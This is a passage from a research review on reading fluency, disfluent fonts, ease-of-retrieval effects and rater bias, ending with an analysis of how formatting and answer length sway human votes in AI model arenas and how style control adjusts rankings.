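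In 2007 Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre gave the three-problem Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton students, half in a hard-to-read font and half in a normal one. The students with the hard-to-read font solved 2.45 problems on average, and the others solved 1.90 (p = 0.03). Alter and colleagues proposed that people mistake the difficulty of reading a problem for the difficulty of solving it, and so switch from quick intuition to slower analysis. By 2015 more than 130 academic articles and three bestselling books, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, had cited the finding.

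Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, 13 of them new. Altogether, 3,657 people had read the problems in a normal font and 3,710 in a hard one:

| | Original: normal font | Original: hard font | All 17: normal font | All 17: hard font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved bat and ball | 80% | 75% | 42% | 41% |
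| Solved widgets | 20% | 80% | 45% | 46% |
| Solved lily pads | 90% | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| Average solved, out of 3 | 1.90 | 2.45 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

The 95% confidence interval for the pooled difference runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved in the hard font to 0.05 more. Even the upper limit is only about a tenth of the original difference. One online experiment supplied about 70% of the participants and could have dominated the pooled result, but an analysis that weighted every experiment equally also found no effect. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit.

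The original benefit came entirely from the widget problem. Only 20% of the students with the normal font solved it, compared with half of 300 other Princeton students, so Meyer and colleagues suspect that the normal-font group was unusually weak on that problem. If half of that group had solved it, the original result would not have been close to significant (p = 0.36). A weak group would explain only half of the gap, though, because the students with the hard font scored as far above the usual 50% as the normal-font group scored below it. The hard font could explain their high score, but it didn't improve results on the other two problems, although most students solved those anyway.

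### Whether it helps people who can solve the problems

Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley replied in 2013 that a hard-to-read font helps only people of high ability. This is plausible, because thinking more doesn't help someone who can't do the algebra. However, in four experiments with 623 Yale students, those who read the normal font solved 2.16 problems on average, and those who read the hard font solved 2.09. In a sample of more than 5,000 people, scores on a short intelligence test also did not predict who benefited from the hard font.

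In the most direct test, Meyer and colleagues waited until people had finished, then told them that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. With this hint, 2,145 people solved all three problems, so they had the ability. Yet before the hint, they had solved about as many problems on average in the normal font (2.46) as in the hard-to-read one (2.45).

The hard font slowed people down from about 50 seconds to 53. They may have spent the extra time just making out the words. In one set of experiments, the font did not make people less confident in their answers, though it should have if they had taken it as a sign that the problems were difficult. In another, it did not widen their pupils, which usually widen when people think hard.

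*The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, a response to Alter and colleagues, distinguishes how easily a person reads a problem from how easily an answer comes to mind, and argues that the two affect thinking differently. Someone may struggle to read the bat-and-ball problem and still think of "10 cents" immediately afterward. If people decide whether to check an answer by how easily it came to mind, a hard-to-read font would give them little reason to check this one.

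The evidence from other reasoning tasks is also weak. Alter and colleagues reported that a hard font helped people judge whether logical arguments were valid, but gave results for only two arguments. They left out four others that showed no benefit, on the grounds that nearly everyone got them right or nearly everyone got them wrong. According to Meyer and colleagues, one later study of such arguments found a benefit and four did not. Two of the team also found that a hard font did not help people notice the mistake in a question about how many animals Moses took on the ark. They replicated an effect on football bets, but it was tiny and disappeared when they reworded the question.

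### Difficulties that help people learn

The claim about memory had more support to begin with, because making study harder sometimes does help people learn. The psychologist Robert Bjork calls such obstacles desirable difficulties. Taylor, Sanson and colleagues (2020) give several examples in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*. People remember words better if they read them aloud, and material better if they space out their study sessions. They also remember information better when they produce part of it themselves, for instance by completing "salt: p_pp_r" instead of reading "salt: pepper". The usual explanation is that the extra effort makes people process the information more deeply and connect it with what they already know.

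Hard-to-read print might have the same effect if it makes people feel that they haven't yet mastered the material. Cognitive load theory suggests the opposite. According to the theory, people can keep only a little information in mind at once, so deciphering letters leaves less capacity for understanding what the words mean.

Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan (2011) tested whether hard-to-read print improves learning, first in a laboratory and then in a school. In the laboratory, 28 people had 90 seconds to learn seven facts about each of three imaginary alien species, such as what it eats. Some read the facts in large black Arial and others in a smaller grey font. About 15 minutes later, they answered seven questions. After the researchers excluded one person as an outlier, those who had read the grey text averaged 86.5% correct and the others 72.8%, a difference of about one question.

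The school study involved 222 students at a public high school in Ohio. The researchers chose courses in which one teacher taught at least two classes with the same materials. They randomly chose which classes got worksheets and slides in a hard-to-read font, and left the other classes' materials unchanged. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Fortune Favors the Bold (and the Italicized)* by Oppenheimer, Diemand-Yauman and Vaughan (2010), the hard-to-read fonts were Haettenschweiler, Monotype Corsiva and italic Comic Sans. When the researchers had no electronic file, they blurred the text by moving the paper while photocopying it. The teachers knew only that the study was about fonts.

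After between a week and a half and nearly a month, the students took their normal tests. Those with the hard fonts scored higher overall (d = 0.45). The table gives average scores in standard deviations from the average for each course:

| Course | Normal materials | Hard-to-read materials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Placement English | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Honors English | −0.18 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
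| Honors physics | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Regular physics | −1.13 | 0.42 | 1.55 |
| Honors chemistry | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Honors history | −0.18 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

A worksheet's font is very unlikely to have raised regular physics scores by one and a half standard deviations. One class was probably stronger than the other to begin with, or had better lessons. The simple average of the six differences is 0.46, but it falls to 0.24 without regular physics.

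Diemand-Yauman and colleagues also assigned whole classes to a font but analysed the results as if they had assigned each student separately. Classmates share lessons, a timetable and one another's company, so their scores tend to be similar. The study therefore provides much less independent evidence than 222 separately assigned students would, and the published p-value of less than 0.001 is too small.

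Even if the hard-to-read fonts in the original experiments did help, the difficulty may not have been the reason. Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015) point out in *Fortune is fickle* that these fonts were also unusual, so they may have attracted more attention. Diemand-Yauman and colleagues had thought this explanation unlikely because textbooks and classrooms already use a wide range of fonts, but they could not rule it out. Rummer and colleagues found no benefit from hard-to-read materials in their own experiments.

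### The pooled evidence on learning

In their 2015 paper, Meyer and colleagues still thought that hard fonts might help memory though not reasoning, because reading words slowly might make them easier to remember. Three years later, a meta-analysis found no such benefit. Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018), in *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes*, combined 25 articles on learning from written or spoken texts. A positive number means a higher value for the harder version:

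| Outcome | Effect (d) | 95% interval | Number of effects | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.11 | 39 | 3,135 |
| Transfer to new problems | 0.03 | −0.19 to 0.24 | 8 | 939 |
| Predicted learning | −0.43 | −0.65 to −0.20 | 8 | 901 |
| Study time, when learners set their own pace | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.76 | 9 | 689 |

People spent longer on the harder versions and expected to remember less, but on average they remembered about the same amount. The extra time brought no gain, which does not fit the idea that difficulty makes study more effective. The result does not clearly support cognitive load theory either, because that theory predicts worse recall. Learners may have used the extra time to make up for the harder print, in which case difficulty should reduce recall more when they can't slow down. Among adults, difficulty slightly reduced recall when the experimenter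 set the pace (−0.13), but this effect was not significantly different from the effect when learners set their own pace (−0.09).

Although the average effect on recall was zero, the effect varied between studies. The variation that Xie and colleagues report implies that the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If they follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter are benefits larger than 0.2 and another quarter are losses larger than 0.2. Xie and colleagues tested 13 features of the studies, such as the subject matter and the delay before the test, and none reliably explained which studies found a benefit. A teacher therefore couldn't tell in advance whether a hard-to-read font would help or harm students' recall.

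### Sans Forgetica

The results may have been mixed because researchers had not found the right amount of difficulty. Too little would have no effect, while too much would make the text illegible. A 2017 study by Seufert and colleagues compared several levels of legibility and found slightly better learning at a moderate level. In 2018 a team of specialists in psychology, marketing and graphic design released Sans Forgetica, a typeface they had designed to be moderately hard to read. Its letters slant backwards and have gaps that readers have to fill in.

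Sans Forgetica's makers never published their experiments in a peer-reviewed journal, but they described the results in an interview, which Taylor and colleagues summarise. In the first experiment, 96 students studied word pairs in three hard-to-read typefaces and an ordinary one. They remembered 69% of the pairs in the moderately hard typeface that became Sans Forgetica, only one percentage point more than in the ordinary typeface, and 61% of those in the other two hard ones. In a second experiment, 303 students remembered 57% of the information from passages in Sans Forgetica and 50% from passages in Arial.

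Taylor and colleagues ran four experiments with 882 people. In the first, 151 students rated how hard a passage was to read on a scale from 1 to 7. Sans Forgetica averaged 3.04 and Arial 2.32, so people did find it harder, though not very hard. The other three experiments tested memory, and everyone read some material in each typeface:

| Material tested | Participants | Sans Forgetica | Arial | Difference in points (95% interval) |
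|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 156 | 40.3% | 50.5% | −10.3 (−14.2 to −6.4) |
| Facts from passages | 300 | 74.7% | 73.2% | 1.5 (−0.9 to 3.9) |
| Concepts from passages | 275 | 37.6% | 37.1% | 0.6 (−1.5 to 2.7) |

The result for word pairs probably exaggerates the harm, because each pair appeared for only a tenth of a second and people may not have had time to read the harder letters. The experiments with passages are closer to ordinary study because people read at their own pace. They rule out an advantage as large as the seven points the makers had reported. In both, the difference was also reliably smaller than five points, which Taylor and colleagues treated as the smallest worthwhile gain because it equals about one letter grade.

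Mixing the two typefaces gave Sans Forgetica a good chance of having an effect. According to the discrepancy hypothesis, people notice difficulty more when it follows something easier, so a paragraph in Sans Forgetica should have felt especially hard after one in Arial.

*Sans Forgetica is not desirable for learning* (Geller, Davis and Peterson, 2020) compared the typeface with other study aids in three preregistered experiments. In the first, people remembered word pairs better when they had to fill in missing letters, but Sans Forgetica did not help. In the second, people read a passage about ground water with some sentences highlighted in yellow, set in Sans Forgetica or left plain. Highlighting improved memory for key words compared with plain text, but the typeface did not. In the third, people were no better at recognising material they had read in Sans Forgetica.

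The highlighting result shows that a purely visual change can improve memory without making text harder to read. Sentences in Sans Forgetica must also have stood out from the plain text around them, so standing out was apparently not enough to improve memory. Readers may have taken yellow highlighting as a sign that a sentence was important, whereas an odd typeface doesn't have that meaning.

These experiments tested people soon after they had studied, but some desirable difficulties help only after a delay. In *Sans Forgetica is Not the “Font” of Knowledge*, Wetzler, Pyke and Werner (2021) therefore waited a week before testing 120 students. Each student learned one passage by reading it twice and another by reading it and then trying to recall it. Half read both passages in Sans Forgetica and half in Times New Roman. Students remembered more from the passage they had tried to recall, but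 the typeface made no significant difference. With 60 students for each typeface, however, the study could reliably detect only a benefit of about half a standard deviation or more.

### Why hard print differs from self-testing

Recalling a passage and reading it in a difficult typeface both take extra effort, but Wetzler and colleagues suggest that only recall helps, because its effort goes into connecting ideas. People who test themselves have to link a question with its answer, and the later exam requires the same link. A difficult typeface makes people concentrate on the letters of each word, and the slower reading may make it harder to connect one word with the next.

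A person who sees "salt: p_pp_r" has to think of a word that begins with "p" and goes with salt, whereas a person who sees "pepper" in faint grey type only has to make out the letters and could do so without thinking about salt. Diemand-Yauman and colleagues wrote in 2011 that difficulties help only if they engage processes that support learning. They expected hard-to-read print to do this by making people less confident, but later evidence suggests that people can lose confidence and read more slowly without learning more.

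### Later positive results

Some researchers have continued to find benefits. Tsigeman, Likhanov and colleagues cite several positive results published since 2021 in *Why dysfluent Font does not aid Second Language Learning*. These include Beege and colleagues' finding of a benefit among secondary-school pupils, and Eskenazi and Nix's finding that people with higher verbal ability gained more from hard-to-read print than others did. A 2021 study by Geller and Peterson suggested that Sans Forgetica may help when people don't expect a test. This makes some sense, because people who expect a test may already be reading as carefully as they can.

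The proposed conditions don't fit together well. Tsigeman and colleagues suggest that hard print might help less experienced readers, such as children, because skilled readers skim over the unusual letters. But in the result for verbal ability, stronger readers gained more. Both could be true if hard print helps only when it is difficult enough to slow people down and they have enough mental capacity to cope with it. But that explanation is so flexible that it could fit almost any pattern of results.

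The idea that younger readers benefit has slightly more support. Only five of the 39 effects on recall in the meta-analysis came from people who were not adults. When Xie and colleagues excluded those five, most of the averages became slightly worse for hard print. But one of the five came from the Ohio school study, whose result for regular physics is implausible.

Evidence that hard-to-read fonts help memory after a long delay is also mixed. Weissgerber and Reinhard reported in 2017 that people who had read a text in a hard font remembered about as much after two weeks as they had immediately, while those who had read it in an easy font forgot some of it. However, the first test may have helped people remember. Tsigeman and colleagues avoided this problem by testing some of their 480 Russian university students immediately and others only after two weeks. The students read an English text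 on ground water, and setting it in Sans Forgetica did not improve their memory or comprehension at either time. The font's effect also did not depend on the students' anxiety, gender, English proficiency or Russian vocabulary.

That study was only a mild test of Sans Forgetica, because it used the font for just ten key phrases, or 1.6% of the text. The researchers thought a whole text in the font would be too hard for people reading in a second language. More students dropped out of the Sans Forgetica group before the delayed test, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

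Hard-to-read text may help some readers in some circumstances, but nobody has yet identified a group that benefits reliably. To demonstrate this convincingly, researchers would need to specify the readers and conditions in advance and then find the benefit in a new sample.

### Feeling that one has learned

Ease of reading affects people's predictions of how much they will remember more consistently than it affects their actual memory. In Rhodes and Castel's font-size experiment, people wrongly expected to remember large words better than smaller ones, though they may have simply believed that large words are more memorable, rather than judging by how easy the words were to read. Diemand-Yauman and colleagues suggest that the smaller words did not improve memory because they were not actually hard to read.

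The meta-analysis is better evidence about ease because many of its studies used text that was noticeably harder to read. Its average effect of −0.43 puts the typical prediction for a hard text at about the 33rd percentile of predictions for an easy one. Xie and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Carpenter and colleagues that found a similar result for speech. People watched a video of either a fluent or a disfluent speaker explaining a scientific concept, then predicted how much they would remember ten minutes later. Those who watched the fluent speaker expected to remember more, but the two groups remembered about the same amount.

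A fluent lecture doesn't always raise students' predicted learning. In later experiments by Carpenter and colleagues (2016), students did not predict different amounts of learning from fluent and disfluent lectures. The average for predicted learning is also based on only eight effects, though its confidence interval is well away from zero.

When hard-to-read text lowers people's predictions of how much they will remember, those predictions can become more or less accurate. Suppose people remember 60% of a text whether the type is clear or hard to read. If they expect to remember 70% with clear type and 62% with hard-to-read type, the harder type makes their prediction more accurate. But if they expect 60% with clear type, the same eight-point drop makes them underconfident. Xie and colleagues cite evidence that hard-to-read text can leave people underconfident, so it does not reliably correct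 overconfidence.

These errors matter because people use their sense of progress to decide how to study. According to Diemand-Yauman and colleagues, students tend to judge a study session by how easily they absorbed the material, and teachers may do the same if they don't see how much students remember later. So rereading a clear chapter can seem more productive than struggling to recall it, although recall usually improves memory more. Taylor and colleagues worry that students might make the opposite mistake by putting their notes into Sans Forgetica, taking the added difficulty as a sign of learning and neglecting methods that work.

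The same problem affects anyone who asks an audience to rate an explanation. If listeners say they learned more from one speaker than from another, they may only have found that speaker easier to follow. A short test given later would show whether they had learned more.

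## Warning raters and exposing the source of ease

Making text hard to read does not reliably make people more careful. A more direct approach is to tell raters what might be influencing them so they can correct for it. If the feelings-as-information account is right, they should then discount any ease that comes from presentation.

### Where discounting can fail

Suppose an editor compares two equally good reports, one with a much cleaner layout. That report is easier to read, and the editor takes the ease as a sign of good work. To correct for this, the editor must notice the layout, realise that it accounts for some of the ease, and give the ease less weight.

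Sometimes the editor's preference doesn't come from a feeling of ease. They may have preferred the cleaner report because they understood more of it, or because it looked like the work of a careful author, and learning that the layout made it easier to read changes neither reason. Or the editor may never think of the layout, because good design seldom draws attention to itself, and credit the writer instead. The editor may also be wrong about what is affecting their reading. If they think a noisy office is making it hard to concentrate, a report that reads easily will impress them even more.

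An editor who correctly identifies a report's layout as the source of ease still has to guess how much it raised the score. If two reports both deserve 6 out of 10 and the layout adds a point to one, the editor should subtract one point from that report's score. Subtracting half a point leaves it ahead, while subtracting two puts it a point behind, which is called overcorrection. People have no obvious way to know how much to subtract, because they don't see the score they would have given the same report in a different layout.

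### Six examples or twelve

Much of the evidence on discounting comes from research on ease of recall. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people heard the names of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and said there had been more men. But they could also recall about 50% more of the famous names than of the less famous ones, so they may have relied on the names they remembered rather than on a feeling of ease.

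Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) tested these two explanations against each other in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*. They asked 40 women at a German university to describe either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively, or 6 or 12 when they had behaved unassertively. Pretests had shown that most people could easily think of eight or nine examples but struggled to get past ten. The women then rated their own assertiveness on ten-point scales.

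Women who described assertive behaviour rated their assertiveness at 6.3 after six examples but 5.2 after twelve. Those who described unassertive behaviour gave ratings of 5.2 and 6.2. Listing more examples led to a weaker conclusion, presumably because the women thought they couldn't be very assertive if examples were so hard to find. The pattern was not quite significant (p = 0.07), but it was significant in a second experiment with 158 students. A check of some of the students' answers found that the last examples on the long lists were at least as extreme as those on the short ones, so the students had not run out of good examples.

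In the second experiment, Schwarz and colleagues also told students that most people had found the task easy, or that most had found it hard. They expected students to discount a feeling that most people shared, but this information made no significant difference. In a third experiment, they therefore gave 78 women another explanation for how easy or hard the task felt. The women listened to meditation music while they recalled their examples, and the researchers told them that it helped people remember either assertive or unassertive behaviour. A woman who easily thought of six assertive examples could attribute this to the music if she believed it helped with assertive memories, as could a woman who struggled to find twelve if she believed it helped with unassertive ones.

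The table gives the women's average ratings of their own assertiveness on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Behaviour | Number of examples | Music could explain the ease or difficulty | Music could not explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 6 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Assertive | 12 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Unassertive | 6 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Unassertive | 12 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The women again drew the stronger conclusion from six examples when the music could not explain how the task felt, but from twelve when it could. The difference between the two patterns was significant (p ≈ 0.003, calculated from the printed test statistic).

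Some of these women may have overcorrected for ease they attributed to the music. If they had merely ignored the ease, those who recalled six assertive examples should still have felt more assertive than those who recalled six unassertive ones. Instead they rated themselves lower (3.9 against 5.1). But each group had only nine or ten women, and the difference was not significant in a two-sided test. The women also did not find recalling twelve examples significantly harder than recalling six in this experiment, which weakens an explanation based on felt difficulty.

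### Doubts about the basic effect

People can discount ease of recall only if it affects their judgments. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) pooled 582 effects from 263 studies that asked people for few or many examples. Where researchers had tried to reproduce the original effect and the examples bore directly on the judgment, the average correlation was 0.25 (d of about 0.52). Two corrections for publication bias reduced d to between 0.3 and 0.4.

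*Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, argues that even the corrected figure is too high. It found that seven results from groups of fewer than ten people strongly influenced the correction. Six of them came from one dissertation, whose sample of 198 children had been split by age and topic. When the reanalysis gave larger studies more weight, the corrected correlation was 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.05.

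Corrections of this kind can overshoot, but large replications also found little effect. According to Replication Index, a team repeated 12 experiments with a nationally representative sample and reproduced all but the one on assertiveness, which had 1,323 participants. Groncki and colleagues also repeated the assertiveness experiment, with 661 people in one of their four studies. In three of the studies, people found the longer task harder, as expected, but there was no evidence that this affected how assertive they thought they were. In *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm changed how easy recall felt in two preregistered experiments with 392 people, but this did not change how much people liked the things they were judging.

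Ease of recall may matter more when people have less settled opinions. Replication Index found more convincing evidence for an effect of ease in three studies of how expensive people thought a shop was. But if ease barely affects how assertive people think they are, the music experiment is poor evidence of how they discount it.

Weingarten and Hutchinson also asked whether felt ease explains the effect. They split the effect into an indirect part, which runs from the number of examples through reported ease to the judgment, and a direct part, covering everything else. The two parts were almost equal, at 0.114 and 0.105, so reported ease accounted for about half of the effect. That share may be an overestimate, because people who think of themselves as assertive may also describe any task as easy, which would link the two ratings even if neither affected the other. When Weingarten and Hutchinson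 allowed for plausible amounts of such confounding and of error in measuring ease, the typical indirect part was only a third the size of the direct one.

Their results for discounting are also ambiguous. In 22 comparisons where people could attribute the ease or difficulty to something else, such as music or an oddly shaped writing space, the average effect reversed to −0.25. If people were discounting felt ease, the indirect part of the effect should have shrunk. In the seven comparisons that measured the indirect part, it was 0.07, not reliably different from the 0.10 found elsewhere, while the direct part fell from 0.03 to −0.36. People may have relied more on how many examples they had without relying less on ease. But with so few comparisons, the indirect part could also have been zero.

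Researchers disagree about how easily people can set ease aside. Menon and Raghubir (2003), in *Ease-of-Retrieval as an Automatic Input in Judgments*, concluded that people use ease of recall without intending to, and that it continues to affect their judgments after they have reason to distrust it. But Raghubir and Menon (2005) wrote that ease stops being informative once it has been actively discredited. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) had reported such a case, in which people judged their memory as worse after recalling more events, but not if they had been warned that the task was hard. Yahalom and Schul (2016) found that some conditions changed the ease-of-recall effect, but thought misattribution could not explain the changes. The disagreement may be partly about how strongly ease is discredited, since a passing remark about other people's experience gives someone much less reason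 to distrust a feeling than music they can hear throughout the task.

### When people correct too much

Oppenheimer (2004) asked people how common various surnames were. Famous surnames come to mind easily, so people who relied on ease should have overestimated how common they were. Instead, participants judged famous surnames to be less common than other, about equally frequent surnames. Oppenheimer argued that fame was such an obvious reason for the ease that people discounted it, and discounted it too much.

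This is the opposite of what Tversky and Kahneman found with their lists of men and women. Fame may have been a less obvious source of ease in their experiment, because people were comparing the numbers of men and women and not thinking about each name. But people asked about a famous surname may also suspect a trick question and lower their estimate even if they felt no ease.

The low-toner experiment at the end of Oppenheimer's 2006 paper is closer to the rating of written work. In his other experiments, readers thought less of an author whose text was hard to read. When the text was hard to read because the printer was obviously low on toner, they judged the work more favourably than readers of a normal copy did. Oppenheimer again concluded that the readers had overcorrected. They may equally have felt sorry for the applicant, or read more closely because they had to.

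Overcorrection seems possible but not inevitable when the source of ease is obvious. When researchers pointed out a possible source, the effects of related words on liking for pictures and of legible handwriting on marks disappeared but did not reverse. Garcia-Marques and colleagues, however, suspected overcorrection among their careful, undistracted students. The evidence for overcorrection comes mostly from small experiments.

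A better test would vary how obvious the source of the difficulty is, keep the difficulty itself constant, and ask people how much they thought the difficulty had affected them. If people overcorrect because they overestimate its influence, those who give the highest estimates should show the largest reversals.

### Warnings about repeated statements

Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) explained the illusory truth effect to some participants and asked them to avoid it by considering whether they had already seen each statement in the experiment. This warning made no significant difference in the first experiment. In the second, they added control questions and reminders to make sure participants understood the warning, and it reduced the effect but did not remove it. They found no sign of overcorrection.

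Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz (2020) told people that some of the statements were false, without mentioning repetition. This warning also reduced the effect when people received it before first reading the statements, but not when it came just before the test. A reviewer of the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues suggests that the later warning had no effect because being asked whether a statement is true already acts as a warning. Another reason may be that people weren't told where the feeling of ease came from. People who only become more suspicious can give lower ratings to repeated and new statements alike, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

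Brashier and colleagues (2020) had some people rate the accuracy of statements when they first read them. For these people, repetition did not make falsehoods seem truer, provided they knew enough to recognise them as false. This fits the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, in which repetition had almost no effect after an early truth judgment.

Asking people to judge a statement's accuracy when they first see it therefore has the strongest support, and for some statements it may remove the effect of repetition completely. But it probably doesn't work by making people discount the feeling of ease, because they judge the statement before repetition can influence them. If they then stick to their first answer, someone who wrongly accepts an obscure claim at first will probably accept it again later, so a smaller effect of repetition doesn't guarantee more accurate answers.

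A warning to watch for repetition only has to work until the end of the rating session, but a notice or an accuracy rating at first exposure has to protect people until they meet the claim again, which outside the laboratory could be months later. Few studies of repetition have tested people after so long, so there is little evidence about whether the protection lasts.

People don't seem to correct for repetition without a warning. The same reviewer argues that they are more likely to recognise repetition as the source of ease after a very short delay, which should make the effect smaller in immediate tests. The meta-analysis shows no sign of this.

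### Procedures for raters

Removing a source of ease is more dependable than asking raters to correct for it. If every text appears in the same plain display, layout cannot favour one text over another, whatever raters notice or feel. But a plain display may hide useful structure and make a long text harder to follow, and it does not remove differences in wording. None of these experiments tested whether a uniform display makes ratings more accurate.

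If layout can't be removed, an organiser can prepare each text in two layouts, show each version to different raters and average the scores. Every text then gets the same mix of layouts, so nobody has to guess how much layout affects the scores. Researchers already use such swaps in experiments, including some on handwriting, but they would double the preparation for an ordinary rating task. Statistical style control instead tries to adjust for differences in presentation after people have voted.

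The evidence for scoring accuracy separately is weaker than research on repetition might suggest. In repetition studies, an early accuracy rating helps because people give it before the statement becomes familiar, but raters see an attractive layout from the start. Russell and Tao's raters scored ideas and correctness separately, and typing still lowered both scores. A separate accuracy score is probably more useful if raters must first check specific claims against an outside source, though this combination is also untested here.

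Warnings are easy to add to any of these procedures. The results for repetition suggest naming the particular cue, checking that raters have understood and reminding them as they work. For handwriting and type, explanations and training have sometimes removed the bias and sometimes only reduced it. An organiser can check whether the bias remains by having raters judge a few pairs that match in content but differ in polish, both before and after the warning. If raters still favour the more polished versions afterwards, the warning was too weak, and if they have started to favour the plain versions, they have overcorrected.

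## Formatting and votes for AI answers

Most people who compare AI answers get no training, marking criteria or warning about layout. On a voting arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote, a user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and picks the better one. The site names the models only after the vote. The answers often contain headings, bold type and lists, which models produce with markdown (plain-text marks that a chat interface displays as formatting).

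### How votes become a ranking

Arenas usually turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number for its strength, β. The log-odds that model A beats model B (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal the difference between their strengths:

log [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = β_A − β_B

An arena computes the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that voters never compared directly. It then converts the strengths to a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead means odds of 1.78 to one, or a 64% chance of winning.

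Strength in this model covers anything that wins votes, including formatting. Style control tries to separate formatting from the rest by adding a term for each measured difference in style:

log [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Here Δ₁ might be the difference in the number of bold phrases, usually measured in standard deviations, and γ₁ is the weight that best fits the votes. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.20, and A's answers typically have one standard deviation more bold type than B's. If the weight for bold type is 0.10, half of A's lead is due to bold type in this model. The remaining 0.10 gives A a 52.5% chance of beating B when their answers contain equal amounts of bold type.

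### Length, tone and waiting time

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the organisation that ran the best-known arena, Chatbot Arena, published a ranking that controlled for the length of answers and their numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang divided the difference between two answers' counts by the sum of those counts, so 520 tokens (words or parts of words) against 500 is a small difference in length, while 40 against 20 is a large one. Length mattered far more than any kind of formatting. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

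In April 2025, the arena added two features to the method: the number of emojis in each answer and the answer's tone, which an AI model classified (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). The weight for length was 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold type. If each weight refers to one standard deviation, as in the 2024 method, an answer that much longer than an equally strong rival would win 55.9% of the time, and an answer with that much more bold type would win 50.3%.

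Votes also varied with tone. Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this was because some users had asked the models to make fun of them. If so, those users wanted a harsh tone, and a ranking that controls for tone gives models less credit for providing it.

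Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs an arena inside a chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how users sometimes see a second answer from another model during a conversation and choose between the two. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to prefer answers with more formatting. OpenAI's o3 often sent its answers as plain text, and it rose from ninth to fifth place when Scale AI controlled for markdown.

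Users of Scale AI's arena also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign that the model is thinking hard. If so, they are judging by apparent effort rather than ease, much as someone might infer from a carefully laid-out report that its author was careful. But slower models may also have given better answers in ways the analysis did not measure.

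In July 2026, LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) still published both raw and style-controlled rankings. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compared both with rankings from Compar:IA, a French government arena that applies style control by default.

### Bold type in the French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 French-language votes in which the user had picked a winner. They included only the text that was visible when the person voted, and left out anything the models wrote later in the conversation. The main analysis of formatting covers 137,113 votes on 116 models. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for an answer with one standard deviation more of each feature, after accounting for which models wrote the two answers:

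| Feature | Analysed alone | With other formatting | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not significant) |
| Emojis | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (not significant) | 2.4% |

Except for code blocks, the figures shrink from left to right because these features tend to occur together. Longer answers usually have more headings, lists and bold type, so an analysis that includes only one of these features attributes the effects of the others to it. The last column uses 127,092 votes because some answers lacked language measurements. The smaller sample does not explain the drop for bold type, since the formatting-only figure for bold type in the same votes was 20.4%.

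An 11.0% increase in the odds means that an answer with one standard deviation more bold type than an otherwise evenly matched rival would win about 52.6% of the time (1.11/2.11). This corresponds to a d of about 0.09, close to the small effect of colour contrast on judged truth.

Even such a small advantage, worth about 18 points on the arena scale, can change a model's rank when models are closely matched. In Scale AI's ranking, only 15 points separated the third model from the seventh. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting, length and language together, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. On the live Compar:IA site in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

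In Chatbot Arena's votes, length had a large weight and bold type almost none, whereas in the French votes length added only 8.3% to the odds, less than bold did. The figures aren't directly comparable because Chatbot Arena used a relative measure, in which one bold phrase against none counts the same as thirty against none, while Zilinskas and colleagues used the difference in the number of phrases. The users, languages and other features in the analyses also differed, so it isn't clear from these votes which feature matters most in general.

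The French results also fit poorly with the idea that people vote for whatever is easiest to read. Standard readability scores, based on the length of words and sentences, had little or no association with winning. A more varied vocabulary, measured by the share of different words in each stretch of 50, raised the odds of winning by 16.8%, even though repeating words presumably makes a text easier to process. However, readability scores are crude, and two of the three were designed for English. A varied vocabulary may also reflect more specific information.

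### Votes after one question or several

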